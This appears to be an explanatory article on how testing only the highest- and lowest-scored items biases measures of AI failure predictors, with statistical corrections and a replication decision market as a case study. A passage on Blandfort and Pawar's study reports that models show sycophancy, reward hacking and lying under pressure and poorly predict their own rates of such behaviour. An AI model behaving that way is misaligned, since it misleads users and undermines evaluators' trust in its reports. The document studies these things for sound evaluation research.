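If the top group in the running example has a score of 1, the middle group 0 and the bottom group −1, the slope is the rise in the failure rate per level. It is 29.5 percentage points with or without the middle group. Dropping the middle group raises the standard deviation of the scores from 0.45 to 1, but that of the outcomes only from 0.35 to 0.46, so the correlation rises from 0.38 to 0.64.

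Selecting behaviors by score does not bias the slope if failure rates rise in a straight line with the score. In this example they don't, and the slope stays the same only because the middle behaviors' score happens to equal the average score. A line through the two extremes would predict a failure rate of 30.5% in the middle, three times the actual rate, so an unbiased slope is not enough to predict risk at a given score.

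Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, used simulations to show that psychologists can gain statistical power by studying only people with extreme scores. For each of several true correlations and sample sizes, they drew 10,000 samples from the full range of scores, from the outer thirds and from the outer quarters. The more extreme the selection, the more often they detected the relationship, especially in small samples. This advantage holds when the number of tests is the same, but a researcher who has already tested the whole range and then discards the middle usually loses power.

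The drawback of testing only the extremes is a misleading estimate of how strong the relationship is. In a second set of simulations, with samples of 1,000, extreme selection hardly changed correlations near 0 or 1 but inflated those in between. According to Preacher's later encyclopedia entry, the inflation is greatest near 0.5. If scores are normally distributed and the relationship is linear, testing only the top and bottom quarters would raise a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.62. The running example tests only the top and bottom tenths, which helps explain its larger increase.

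This inflation does not occur when the predictor has no linear relationship to failure. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* reports simulations in which a true correlation of zero stayed at zero on average after extreme selection. A clear difference between the top and bottom groups is therefore good evidence that the predictor carries some information about risk, even though the correlation exaggerates how much.

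### The 27% rule and its limits

Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups*, worked out how large the highest- and lowest-scoring groups should be to detect a relationship. If a researcher tests everyone in both groups, larger groups provide more data, but their average scores are closer together. If scores are normally distributed and the relationship is linear, the best compromise is to put about 25% to 27% of the population in each group. Other statisticians had found the same figure earlier, and it became known as the 27% rule.

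This rule of using groups of 27% doesn't apply when the number of tests is fixed. Preacher and colleagues show that power then keeps rising as the groups become more extreme. An evaluator with money for 100 tests and a pool of 1,000 would therefore detect a linear relationship more easily by sampling from the outer tenths than from the outer quarters, but would leave a larger part of the pool with no tests.

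Feldt advised researchers to use extreme groups to decide whether a linear relationship exists, not to measure its strength. He warned that the method was "almost certain to be abused" by people who would exaggerate trivial results. Preacher and colleagues largely agree. They see a use for the method in pilot studies, to find out whether a relationship exists and its direction. They also advise keeping the original scores within each group, because reducing them to "high" and "low" loses information and statistical power.

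Even then, researchers must assume that the relationship has the same shape in the middle, because two group averages always fit a straight line and cannot reveal a curve. Preacher and colleagues mention a case from psychology in which two variables were strongly related at the ends of the range but had no stable relationship in between. A predictor of AI failures could behave the same way if it recognizes blatant attacks and harmless small talk but cannot sort anything less obvious.

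Some researchers defend the use of extreme groups by arguing that scores in the middle are less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. For a hypothetical 15-question test, Preacher and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.81 for the whole population and 0.88 for the two outer quarters combined, but only 0.35 within either quarter alone. The combined figure is higher because combining two distant groups adds real variation without making any individual score more accurate.

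The same thing can happen when a language model assigns the risk scores and its scores vary somewhat between runs. An evaluator who checks its consistency by rescoring the extreme items may overestimate its consistency on the whole pool. The extreme groups are also less stable than they look. In a simulation by Preacher and colleagues, two rounds of scoring had a correlation of 0.9, yet only 76% of the cases in the outer quarters were still in an outer quarter the second time. With a correlation of 0.8, only 69% were.

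### Does a wider range of scores solve the problem?

One alternative is oversampling, which tests the whole range but takes extra cases from the end of most interest. Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle (2013), in *A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias*, simulated this for an outcome that affected 5% of cases. They made cases in the top quarter of scores up to eight times as likely to be sampled as other cases. The estimated effects shrank slightly, but too little to matter in most behavioral research. Keeping some middle cases thus seemed to avoid the inflation caused by testing only extreme groups.

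This finding is less reassuring for someone measuring a predictor's quality, because Hauner and colleagues measured effects with logistic regression coefficients, which, like a slope, do not depend directly on the spread of scores. Preacher and colleagues cite earlier warnings that oversampling the extremes seriously inflates R², the share of variation that a predictor explains.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator runs a third of the tests in each group and treats the results as a random sample. The correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.57 and recall from 98% to 85%, both still far above their true values of 0.38 and 43%. The AUC rises slightly, from 0.85 to 0.86. The new tests fill in the missing information about the middle, but the evaluator has to weight each group by its share of the pool to use it properly.

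### Calibration in the middle

A calibration check applies only to the scores that the evaluator tested. Suppose the predictor in the running example gives each top scenario a 60% chance of failing, each middle scenario 30% and each bottom scenario 1%. Its predictions match the observed rates exactly at the extremes, but it predicts 240 failures in the middle, where there are only 80.

On the extremes, the predictor has a Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better), while a constant forecast that gives every scenario a 14.1% chance of failing scores 0.239. On the whole pool, the predictor scores 0.129 and the constant forecast scores 0.121. Someone who needs probabilities would therefore do better with the constant forecast, even though the predictor looks excellent on the tested groups.

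A predictor can also rank the whole pool well but be poorly calibrated. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four inputs that their own system used to forecast training failures. The two ranked the cases almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.785 and 0.801, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a Brier score of 0.206, worse than their system's 0.134. Forecasting 22% for every case, the actual share of failures, would have scored about 0.17, which is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

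### Comparing two predictors

Evaluators often compare two predictors to see which is better, but the comparison is unfair if one predictor's rankings determined which items were tested. Suppose predictor A is the one in the running example, and predictor B is equally good. B also has 60 failures among its top 100 scenarios, 80 in its middle 800 and 1 in its bottom 100, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's. The evaluator tests the scenarios that A ranked highest and lowest and scores both predictors on the results.

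| Measure | Whole pool, A or B | A on A's extremes | B on A's extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 43% | 98% | 43% |
| Specificity | 95% | 71% | 95% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 80% |

A appears better on AUC and recall, and B on specificity and precision, although the two are equally good on all four. The selection leaves precision unbiased only for the predictor used to choose the scenarios. B's precision is too high because failures make up 30.5% of the tested scenarios instead of 14.1%, so any scenario B flags is more likely to be a failure.

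If the evaluator had tested B's extremes, the columns would have been reversed. Testing the scenarios A is least certain about would usually put A at a disadvantage. A fair comparison requires choosing scenarios without regard to either predictor's scores, or weighting the results to undo the selection.

### Predictors tested on items they did not choose

Several recent studies meet this condition. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on all 1,140 Python problems in the benchmark BigCodeBench, and separately asked them to estimate their chance of solving each one. All the models overestimated their overall success rate. Chen and colleagues tested their forecasters on 426 combinations of model, dataset and type of failure. To imitate forecasting for a new and stronger model, they excluded the five most capable models and the test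 datasets from the training data.

Williams and colleagues forecast rates of misbehavior from a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations. They report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of category and model. No predictor picked the conversations, but the spread of the rates still affects the correlation. Some kinds of misbehavior are many times more common than others, so a forecast can have a high correlation by getting those large differences right while missing smaller changes between models.

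*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether language models can predict their own behavior. It uses nine evaluations, covering problems such as sycophancy, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and lying under pressure, and divides each into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar tested 15 methods of predicting these rates. They chose the settings for most evaluations using one set of conditions, then scored every method once on a separate test set that they had fixed in advance.

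| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions instead | 0.24 |
| The exact questions, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

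The models predicted their own behavior no better than that of AI agents in general, and the measured behavior of other models was a much better guide than either prediction. Self-reports were also poorly calibrated, understating the measured rates by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 points on PropensityBench, a benchmark of risky behavior.

An extreme-groups design would have made this comparison harder to interpret. If the researchers had used other models' behavior to predict the riskiest and safest conditions and tested only those, they would probably have inflated the best method's correlation further. Choosing by self-report would sometimes have been impossible, because Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not be used to rank the subjects.

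Blandfort and Pawar excluded combinations of model and evaluation in which the measured behavior was too noisy or too nearly constant to rank. This may raise the average correlation, since those combinations offered little to predict. But the exclusion rule uses only the measured behavior, not the predictions, so it cannot favor one prediction method over another.

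## Correcting results that come only from the extremes

An evaluator who has tested only the top and bottom of a ranking may be unable to test the rest later, perhaps because the budget has run out or the developer has withdrawn the model. Psychologists, medical statisticians and economists have developed corrections for data from skewed selections like this one. Some bring the figures in the running example much closer to the truth. But each correction needs either some results from the middle or an assumption in their place, and the evaluator cannot check that assumption with results from the extremes alone.

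### Adjusting a correlation for the spread of scores

The oldest of these corrections applies to the correlation between risk scores and failures, which is too high when the tested scores are more spread out than those in the pool. Karl Pearson published the formula in 1903, and psychologists usually know it from Robert Thorndike's 1949 treatment. In a form equivalent to the one that Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, provides for statistical software, it reads:

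**r = r′u / √(1 + r′²(u² − 1))**

Here r′ is the correlation among the tested items, r is the estimated correlation in the whole pool, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the pool divided by their standard deviation among the tested items.

Researchers normally use the formula to raise a correlation. A college knows the grades only of the students it admitted, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, so u is above 1. In an example from *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, the correlation between two American admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, is 0.66 in the full dataset but only 0.43 among people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. Scores in the full dataset are 1.95 times as spread out as in the selected group, and the formula turns 0.43 into 0.68, close to the true value.

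Testing the extremes makes u smaller than 1, and the same formula then lowers the correlation. Preacher and colleagues pointed this out in 2005 but had not seen any recent study use the formula this way. In their US Air Force report *Correction for Range Restriction*, Carretta and Ree (2021) call the effect of extreme selection "range enhancement" and warn against using the formula when the relationship is not linear. Under ideal conditions, the formula is exact. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, testing only the top and bottom quarters raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.62. In that case u is 0.73, and the formula returns 0.5.

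In the running example, r′ is 0.64 and u is 0.45. The formula gives 0.35, which is much closer to the true correlation of 0.38 than r′ is. This is partly luck, because the formula would give 0.35 whatever the failure rate in the middle. The true correlation would be 0.52 if 1% of the middle failed and 0.27 if 40% failed.

The formula assumes that failure rises in a straight line with the score and that outcomes vary equally around that line at every score. Pass/fail results generally break the second assumption, because outcomes vary much more in a group where 60% fail than in one where 1% fail. Even if the middle failed at exactly 30.5%, the rate on a straight line between the extremes, the true correlation would be 0.29 rather than 0.35, because outcomes in the middle would vary more than outcomes at the extremes do on average.

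A correction based on false assumptions can be worse than none. In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (1983), Gross and Fleischman used six sets of test scores from 913 schoolchildren. Every set broke at least one of the correction's assumptions. They selected high scorers in various ways, mostly using a second test as well as the first, and compared the corrected correlation with the known one. In five sets, the correction consistently helped when selection depended partly or wholly on the second test. In the remaining set, where the outcome rose steeply and varied less at high scores, it usually made the estimate worse. Because they selected only high scorers, the size of their errors does not carry over to a design that tests both ends. But AI risk scores could plausibly rise steeply at the top too, if most scenarios are fairly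 safe and a few are very dangerous.

### The dispute over corrections in personnel research

Psychologists who study hiring want to know how well a test predicts job applicants' performance, but employers can measure performance only among the people they hire. The formula that corrects for this requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which many studies do not report. Psychologists have argued since 2022 about how large the correction should be.

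Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers filled this gap with values of u that were far too large. One European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests covered 120 studies but had estimates of u for only 20, averaging 1.61. It applied that average to all 120 studies and also corrected for unreliable measures of job performance, which raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. But 78% of the studies had tested current employees, whom employers had probably chosen mainly by other means, such as interviews. Such selection typically narrows the spread of test scores by less than 10%.

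Some researchers had also inferred u from hiring rates, as if employers chose people on the test score alone. Sackett and colleagues illustrate the error with SAT scores at 174 colleges. The colleges admitted 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a u of 1.54 if they had considered only the SAT. The actual average was 1.2. After removing corrections they considered unjustified, Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20. They recommended not correcting studies of current employees without credible information about the applicants.

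*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) objects that a range may have been narrowed even when information about the narrowing is missing. It proposes estimating the applicants' spread from national data and adjusting it downward, because applicants for one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to a related critique, Sackett's team said they support correction when the necessary information exists. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading". Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reject most of their criticisms in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*.

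AI evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by calculating u directly, since their predictor has scored every item in the pool. They would face the hiring researchers' problem only if they borrowed u from another evaluation or wanted to generalize to a pool they had not scored. Even with an exact u, they still have to rely on the assumptions about the middle.

### Correcting recall and specificity

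Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction for verification bias. It estimates how many cases of disease doctors would have found among patients with each test result if they had checked everyone. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients scanned for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy to those with abnormal scans, but some decline, and a few patients with normal scans have one anyway.

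| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (recall) of 91%. Of the 60 biopsied patients without cancer, 35 had normal scans, a specificity of 58%. The correction works in three steps:

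1. Find the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each group: 50/75 for abnormal scans and 5/40 for normal ones.
2. Multiply each rate by the size of its group, which gives 66.7 and 50 cases of disease. The remaining 33.3 and 350 patients are healthy.
3. Recalculate the measures from these totals. Sensitivity is 66.7/116.7, or 57%, and specificity is 350/383.3, or 91%.

The scan was poor at finding cancer and good at ruling it out, the opposite of what the uncorrected results suggested. The calculation is a form of inverse-probability weighting, in which each biopsied patient with a normal scan counts as ten patients.

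For this to work, the biopsied patients in each group must resemble the others in that group. Whether a patient has a biopsy can depend on the scan result but not on anything else related to disease. If doctors chose the patients with normal scans whose symptoms worried them most, the estimate of 50 missed cancers would be too high. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by testing the low-scoring scenarios that looked most suspicious and treating them as typical of the rest.

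Alonzo describes a "doubly robust" version that combines a model of the chance that a patient has the disease with a model of the chance that doctors check for it. Its estimates approach the true values in large samples if either model is correct, but every kind of patient must still have some chance of being checked.

The running example does not meet this requirement because the evaluator ran no tests in the middle, so the failure rate there is undefined (0 divided by 0). An evaluator could miss the problem by sorting the scenarios into only two groups, flagged and unflagged. The 50 tests from the bottom group would then stand for all 900 unflagged scenarios, and the "corrected" recall would be 60/(60 + 9), or 87%, instead of 43%.

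Evaluators can at least show that their uncorrected figures are wrong. Alonzo describes a method that plots every pair of sensitivity and specificity values that the missing results could produce. In the emergency-room study of chest pain, the uncorrected pair is not among them. The same is true of the running example, where the tests at the extremes give a recall of 98% and a specificity of 71%. These figures cannot both be right, because that recall would require that nothing in the middle failed and that specificity would require that everything there did.

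### When a few missed cases decide the result

The correction can be unstable even when every group has some results. In the scan example, 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the sensitivity for smaller numbers.

| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

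One patient out of 500 can therefore change the result by 10 points or more. Differences this large easily arise by chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 5 in 40 runs from 4% to 27%.

Cronin and Vickers then tested how this affects the AUC. They simulated 5,000 patients, about a tenth of them diseased, with a true AUC of 0.750. They revealed the disease status of about 10% of the patients, favoring those with high test results, and applied the correction. In five runs on the same patients, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. In each run, between 0 and 4 of the patients whose status they revealed had the disease despite a below-median test result.

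The AUC did not simply fall as that number rose. The run with no such patients gave 0.812, while two runs with two each gave 0.690 and 0.550, likely in part because the AUC also depends on how low those patients' results were. In the lowest tenth of results, only about 3 of 500 patients had their status revealed, so a single diseased patient among those 3 would stand for about 170 patients.

They repeated the simulation 2,000 times for several patterns of checking:

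| Share of patients checked | Pattern of checking | Central 95% of corrected AUCs | Confidence intervals containing the true AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strongly favoring high results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | Slightly favoring high results | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Strongly favoring high results | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost none in the lowest 30% of results | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

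Checking about 500 patients across the whole range gave a more reliable AUC than checking about 3,000 but almost none with the lowest results. In the first pattern, the correction was nearly unbiased, but a study of 5,000 patients was only about as precise as a fully checked study of 100.

The instability also affects published research. A study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no cancers among the women who tested negative and had a follow-up examination. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one cancer in that group would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a study of a heart scan found 32 missed cases and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%. With 25 missed cases, that figure would have risen only to 68%, and with 40 it would have fallen only to 62%.

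In the running example, a few tests from the middle would make the correction possible but imprecise. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 randomly chosen middle scenarios. If 2 of them fail, which is the average, the evaluator would estimate 80 failures in the middle and get the correct recall of 43%. If only 1 fails, the estimated recall is 59%, and if 3 fail, it is 33%. There is about a 12% chance that none fail, in which case the evaluator would estimate that the middle contains no failures and that recall is 98%.

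### Filling in the middle with a fitted curve

With no results from the middle, an evaluator can fit a curve to the extremes and use it to predict the missing failure rates. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) develops a version of this for cases such as college admissions, where nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have graduated. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, to the applicants with known outcomes. The curve gives each of the others a probability of success, which a computer uses to draw a success or failure. In this method, called multiple imputation, the computer repeats the draws many times, allowing for uncertainty in the fitted curve, and the researchers average the results from the completed datasets.

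An evaluator could use the completed data to estimate overall risk, recall or any other measure. In simulations, Pfaffel and colleagues found that the method estimated correlations with pass/fail outcomes more accurately than Thorndike's formulas. It also gave a valid estimate of the overall success rate, which the formulas do not provide. The method was more accurate when the college admitted a larger share of applicants, leaving fewer outcomes to fill in. The simulated colleges admitted people from the top down, so the curve had to extend below the known cases. An extreme-groups design has known cases on both sides of the gap, but still has no data to guide the curve within it.

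Suppose that scenarios in the top group of the running example have scores near 0.95, those in the bottom group have scores near 0.05, and the middle is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. A logistic curve through failure rates of 60% and 1% is:

**log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.87 + 5.56 × score**

Here p is the probability of failure. The curve predicts an average failure rate of 16.8% in the middle, or about 134 failures, compared with the actual 80. The estimated overall risk is 19.5%, compared with a true rate of 14.1% and a naive rate of 30.5%. The estimated recall of 31% is also much closer to the true 43% than the 98% measured at the extremes.

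If 40% of the middle failed, the true overall risk would be 38.1%, but the curve would still give 19.5%. The naive rate of 30.5% would then be the better estimate.

The logistic curve is also only one of many that fit. Each curve in the next table passes exactly through the observed rates at both extremes.

| Shape of the curve | Predicted failure rate in the middle | Estimated overall risk |
|---|---|---|
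| Straight line | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Probit (an S-shape based on the normal distribution) | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| Logistic | 16.8% | 19.5% |
| Exponential (equal steps in score multiply the rate equally) | 12.8% | 16.3% |

The exponential curve happens to come closest here, but the test results give no reason to choose it over the others. Statistical software would calculate a margin of error for each estimate on the assumption that the chosen shape is correct. Multiple imputation has the same limitation, because it fills in every dataset using the same kind of curve.

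The estimate also depends heavily on whether the tests include the one scenario in the bottom group that would fail. Suppose 30 of the 50 top scenarios fail, as expected. If the evaluator finds the failure at the bottom, the observed rate there is 2% and the logistic estimate of overall risk is 22%. If the evaluator misses it, the observed rate is 0% and the best-fitting curve drops abruptly to zero just below the top group. The curve then predicts no failures in the middle, and the estimate of overall risk falls to 6%. Analysts can prevent this by adding a penalty for very steep curves, but the penalty then largely determines the estimate for the middle.

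### Selection models for publication bias

Economists and psychologists face a related problem when they use published research, because journals are more likely to publish some results than others. A selection model estimates how much more likely those results are to be published, then corrects for the difference. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) shows how to do this without knowing how many studies went unpublished.

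One of their methods uses replications, which are repeats of published studies. Suppose that each replication is the same size as the original and that its result becomes public whatever it is. If journals had published every original, pairs in which only the original was significant would be as common as pairs in which only the replication was. If researchers instead find 40 of the first kind and 4 of the second, this implies that insignificant originals were a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones.

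Their other method needs no replications. It compares precise and imprecise published studies, assuming that both investigate effects of similar size. The imprecise results should then look like the precise ones with more random noise added. If too few of the imprecise results fall just below the threshold for significance, the size of the shortage shows how strongly journals prefer significant findings.

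Researchers can then reweight the published results. If journals have published 200 significant and 20 insignificant results, and insignificant results were a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones, each insignificant result counts ten times. The estimated share of significant results among all completed studies falls from 91% to 50%. Andrews and Kasy also correct individual estimates, replacing each with the true effect for which a published result would be equally likely to fall above or below that estimate. If the estimate barely reached significance, the corrected value is usually much closer to zero.

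The reweighting is inverse-probability weighting with estimated probabilities, so it also fails when a probability is zero. If journals published no insignificant results, there would be none to give more weight. Researchers could still try to infer the missing results by assuming a distribution for the true effects. The published studies provide some information about the unpublished ones because the same true effect can produce a significant result in one study and an insignificant one in another, but the answer may depend heavily on the assumed distribution.

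An AI evaluator who tests only the extremes has even less information to work with. The evaluator knows the chances of selection without estimating them, but the chance for the middle scenarios is zero. Random noise in the results also doesn't connect the groups the way it connects significant and insignificant studies, because a test of a top scenario measures only that scenario. A replication project that repeats only the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked studies leaves the same kind of gap.

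## A replication project that tested the highest- and lowest-ranked studies

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had researchers bet on which published experiments would replicate. They then repeated mainly the experiments with the highest and lowest market prices, plus only two picked at random from the middle. Those two make it possible to see how much the project's overall result depends on the studies it skipped.

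### How a market chose the studies

The pool was 41 social science experiments published in the journal PNAS between 2015 and 2018. All had recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each reported at least one statistically significant result. The team searched for every experiment that met its criteria, found 44, and dropped three it could not feasibly repeat.

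In November 2021, 162 social scientists traded for two weeks on whether each result would replicate. Each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50. A share in a study paid out if the study replicated, so its price was the market's estimate of the probability of replication. Every price started at 50%, and the final prices ranged from 20.9% to 92.9%.

The traders knew from the start that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. Economists call this a decision market, as opposed to a prediction market, where the list is fixed in advance. A study counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The repeats had 1,018 participants on average, compared with 292 in the originals.

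| Group | Studies | Repeated | Replicated | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 12 | 10 | 86.6% |
| Middle | 17 | 2 | 0 | about 57% |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 12 | 4 | 29.6% |
| All | 41 | 26 | 14 | 57.6% |

The average price in the middle follows from the other three averages.

### Why honest trading needed the random picks

The team paid traders only for shares in studies it repeated. Without the random picks, a share in a study that ended up in the middle of the ranking would have paid nothing, however well the trader had judged it. Holzmeister and colleagues point out that traders would then have had a reason to trade only on the studies most likely to be chosen, and the prices of middle-ranked studies would have carried little information. In its *Invitation to Decision Markets* (2021), the team therefore promised prospective traders that every study had some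 chance of selection.

A small chance of selection does not give traders enough reason to buy underpriced shares if the payoff is the same for every study. A study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the team paid 17/2, or 8.5, tokens for each correct share in a randomly selected study, compared with 1 token for a correct share in the top or bottom group. Suppose a trader believes that a study has a 70% chance of replicating. If the study ends up in the top or bottom group, a share in it is worth 0.7 tokens on average. If it ends up in the middle, the share is worth 2/17 × 8.5 × 0.7, which is also 0.7. With a payoff of 1 token, the share would be worth only about 0.08 in the middle, and the trader would refuse to buy it for 0.5 tokens even though it was underpriced.

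This is inverse-probability weighting applied to payments. AI evaluators who pay forecasters for accuracy on the tested behaviors would need a similar rule. Otherwise the forecasters have little reason to think hard about behaviors they expect the evaluator to skip.

### How many of the 41 would have replicated

The team weighted the payments but not the overall replication rate, which was 14 out of 26, or 54%. Holzmeister and colleagues compare this with rates of 36%, 61% and 62% in three earlier projects. They warn about small samples but conclude that these online experiments replicate about as well as laboratory experiments.

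Readers can calculate a weighted rate from the published counts. Each study at the extremes had an inclusion probability of 1 and counts once, while each random pick counts 8.5 times:

**(10 + 4 + 8.5 × 0) / 41 = 14/41 = 34%**

That is 20 points below the reported rate, but the weighted estimate would have been very different if either random pick had replicated.

| Random picks that replicate | Unweighted rate | Weighted estimate for all 41 |
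|---|---|---|
| 0 (the actual result) | 54% | 34% |
| 1 | 58% | 55% |
| 2 | 62% | 76% |

The weighted estimate is unbiased over all the pairs the team could have drawn, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points if about half of the middle studies would replicate. Repeating ten studies picked at random from the 41 would have given about the same precision, and repeating 26 would have cut the standard error to about 6 points.

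Two failures rule out very little. If 12 of the 17 middle studies would replicate, two picked at random would both fail about 7% of the time, and the true rate for the pool would be 63%. The 34% figure is the lowest rate the results allow, because it assumes that all 17 middle studies would fail. If the 15 that nobody repeated would all replicate, the rate is 29 out of 41, or 71%.

The 34% is also doubtful because it implies that studies with middling prices replicate less often than those with the lowest prices, which would be odd if the market had some skill. If the replication rate for the middle group is between the rates observed in the bottom and top groups, the overall rate lies between 48% and 69%. The reported 54% falls inside that range and may well be close to the truth, but the support for it comes from this assumption about the middle group rather than from results in that group.

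### Why similar average prices do not settle the matter

The 26 repeated studies had an average price of 58.5%, almost the same as the 57.6% for all 41. Similar average prices imply similar replication rates only if the chance of replicating rises in a straight line with price. A line through the results for the top and bottom groups would put the replication rate at about 57% for the middle group and about 58% for the whole pool.

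The true relationship between price and replication rate could easily be nonlinear. If only studies with very high prices are reliable, those in the middle would replicate about as often as the bottom group, and the overall rate would be 48%, even though the average price would be the same.

The market was well calibrated for the top and bottom groups, but it may still have been too optimistic about the studies in between. It forecast that 86.6% of the top group and 29.6% of the bottom group would replicate, and 83.3% and 33.3% did. Earlier markets were less accurate on average. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled data in which traders overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. If this market was similarly optimistic, it must have overestimated the replication rate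 of the middle studies, and the team had only two results there to detect that.

Those two results also have a large effect on the market's Brier score. It was 0.188 on the repeated studies, clearly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The two random picks had an average price of about 63%, and both failed to replicate. Counting each of them 8.5 times raises the Brier score to at least 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50%. Two studies are weak evidence against the market, but they are a reason to read the 0.188 as a measure of its performance on the extremes.

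### How well the prices predicted replication

The correlation between price and replication was 0.505 across the 26 repeated studies (p = 0.008). The team called this "suggestive" because it had set a threshold of 0.005 for statistical significance. The difference of 50 percentage points between the top and bottom groups was also suggestive (p = 0.036).

Holzmeister and colleagues expected a correlation of about 0.67. They estimated this by drawing 41 studies at random from the data of earlier prediction markets, applying their selection rule, calculating the correlation, and repeating the process 10,000 times. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, the correlation in the same pooled data without any selection was 0.58. Choosing mostly the highest- and lowest-ranked studies therefore raised the correlation the team expected by about 0.09.

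The range formula can remove this boost from the actual result. The standard deviation of prices was 23.6 points for all 41 studies. For the 26, the published group averages imply a standard deviation of at least about 27 points, the value if every study had its group's average price. It cannot have been much above 30 points, because any variation within the groups also counts toward the known total for all 41. With these limits, the formula lowers the correlation from 0.505 to between 0.42 and 0.45.

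A rough check of the formula is to apply it, with the same spreads, to the expected correlation of 0.67. This gives between 0.58 and 0.61, close to the 0.58 in the unselected data. The earlier markets may have had a different spread of prices, so the agreement could be partly luck.

In another set of markets, prices did not affect the choice of studies. Chandrashekar and colleagues ran these markets on 28 replications of well-known experiments in psychology and decision making. Students and early-career researchers at the University of Hong Kong did the replications. The project's coordinator had picked the experiments largely for their influence, and the markets covered all the replications planned for 2019 and 2020. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, and 57% of the results replicated, compared with a forecast of 70%.

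This is almost the same as the corrected figure for the decision market, although neither is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 28 studies runs from 0.07 to 0.69, and the interval for the uncorrected 0.505 runs from 0.15 to 0.71. Adjusting for the choice of extremes matters less here than the small number of studies, but it becomes more important when comparing markets. Holzmeister and colleagues note that 0.505 lies within the range of three earlier markets, whose correlations were 0.30, 0.42 and 0.84, but say they had expected a stronger correlation because of how they chose the studies.

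### Why the team tested the extremes

The team mainly wanted to find out whether a decision market could tell replicable findings from unreplicable ones. Earlier prediction markets had been somewhat accurate, but decision markets have more complicated rules and incentives, and nobody had systematically tested them for choosing replications. Selecting the extremes gave the most statistical power. In the simulations, 26 studies gave a 91% chance of detecting the relationship at the strict 0.005 threshold. Psychologists who criticize the use of extreme groups accept it for testing whether a relationship exists.

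Holzmeister and colleagues suggest different rules for different goals. Someone who wants to find and correct false discoveries could repeat the studies with the lowest prices, plus at least one random study so that traders have a reason to bet honestly. This resembles testing only the AI behaviors with the highest risk scores, and it would make the literature look less reliable than it is if the market predicts better than chance. Someone who wants to learn as much as possible from each replication could choose studies priced near 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain. That rule would cover the studies missed by testing only the extremes, but it would make the market look worse at predicting results, since the prices would hardly differ.

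They also suggest that a market may be unnecessary. Before trading began, the same people had estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey. Their average answers correlated at 0.90 with the final market prices. The answers correlated at 0.476 with the outcomes, almost as high as the market's 0.505. The team also mentions simpler options, including the original study's p-value, which correlated at −0.40 with replication. An AI evaluator might likewise get nearly the same ranking from a quick poll of experts as from a more elaborate forecasting exercise.

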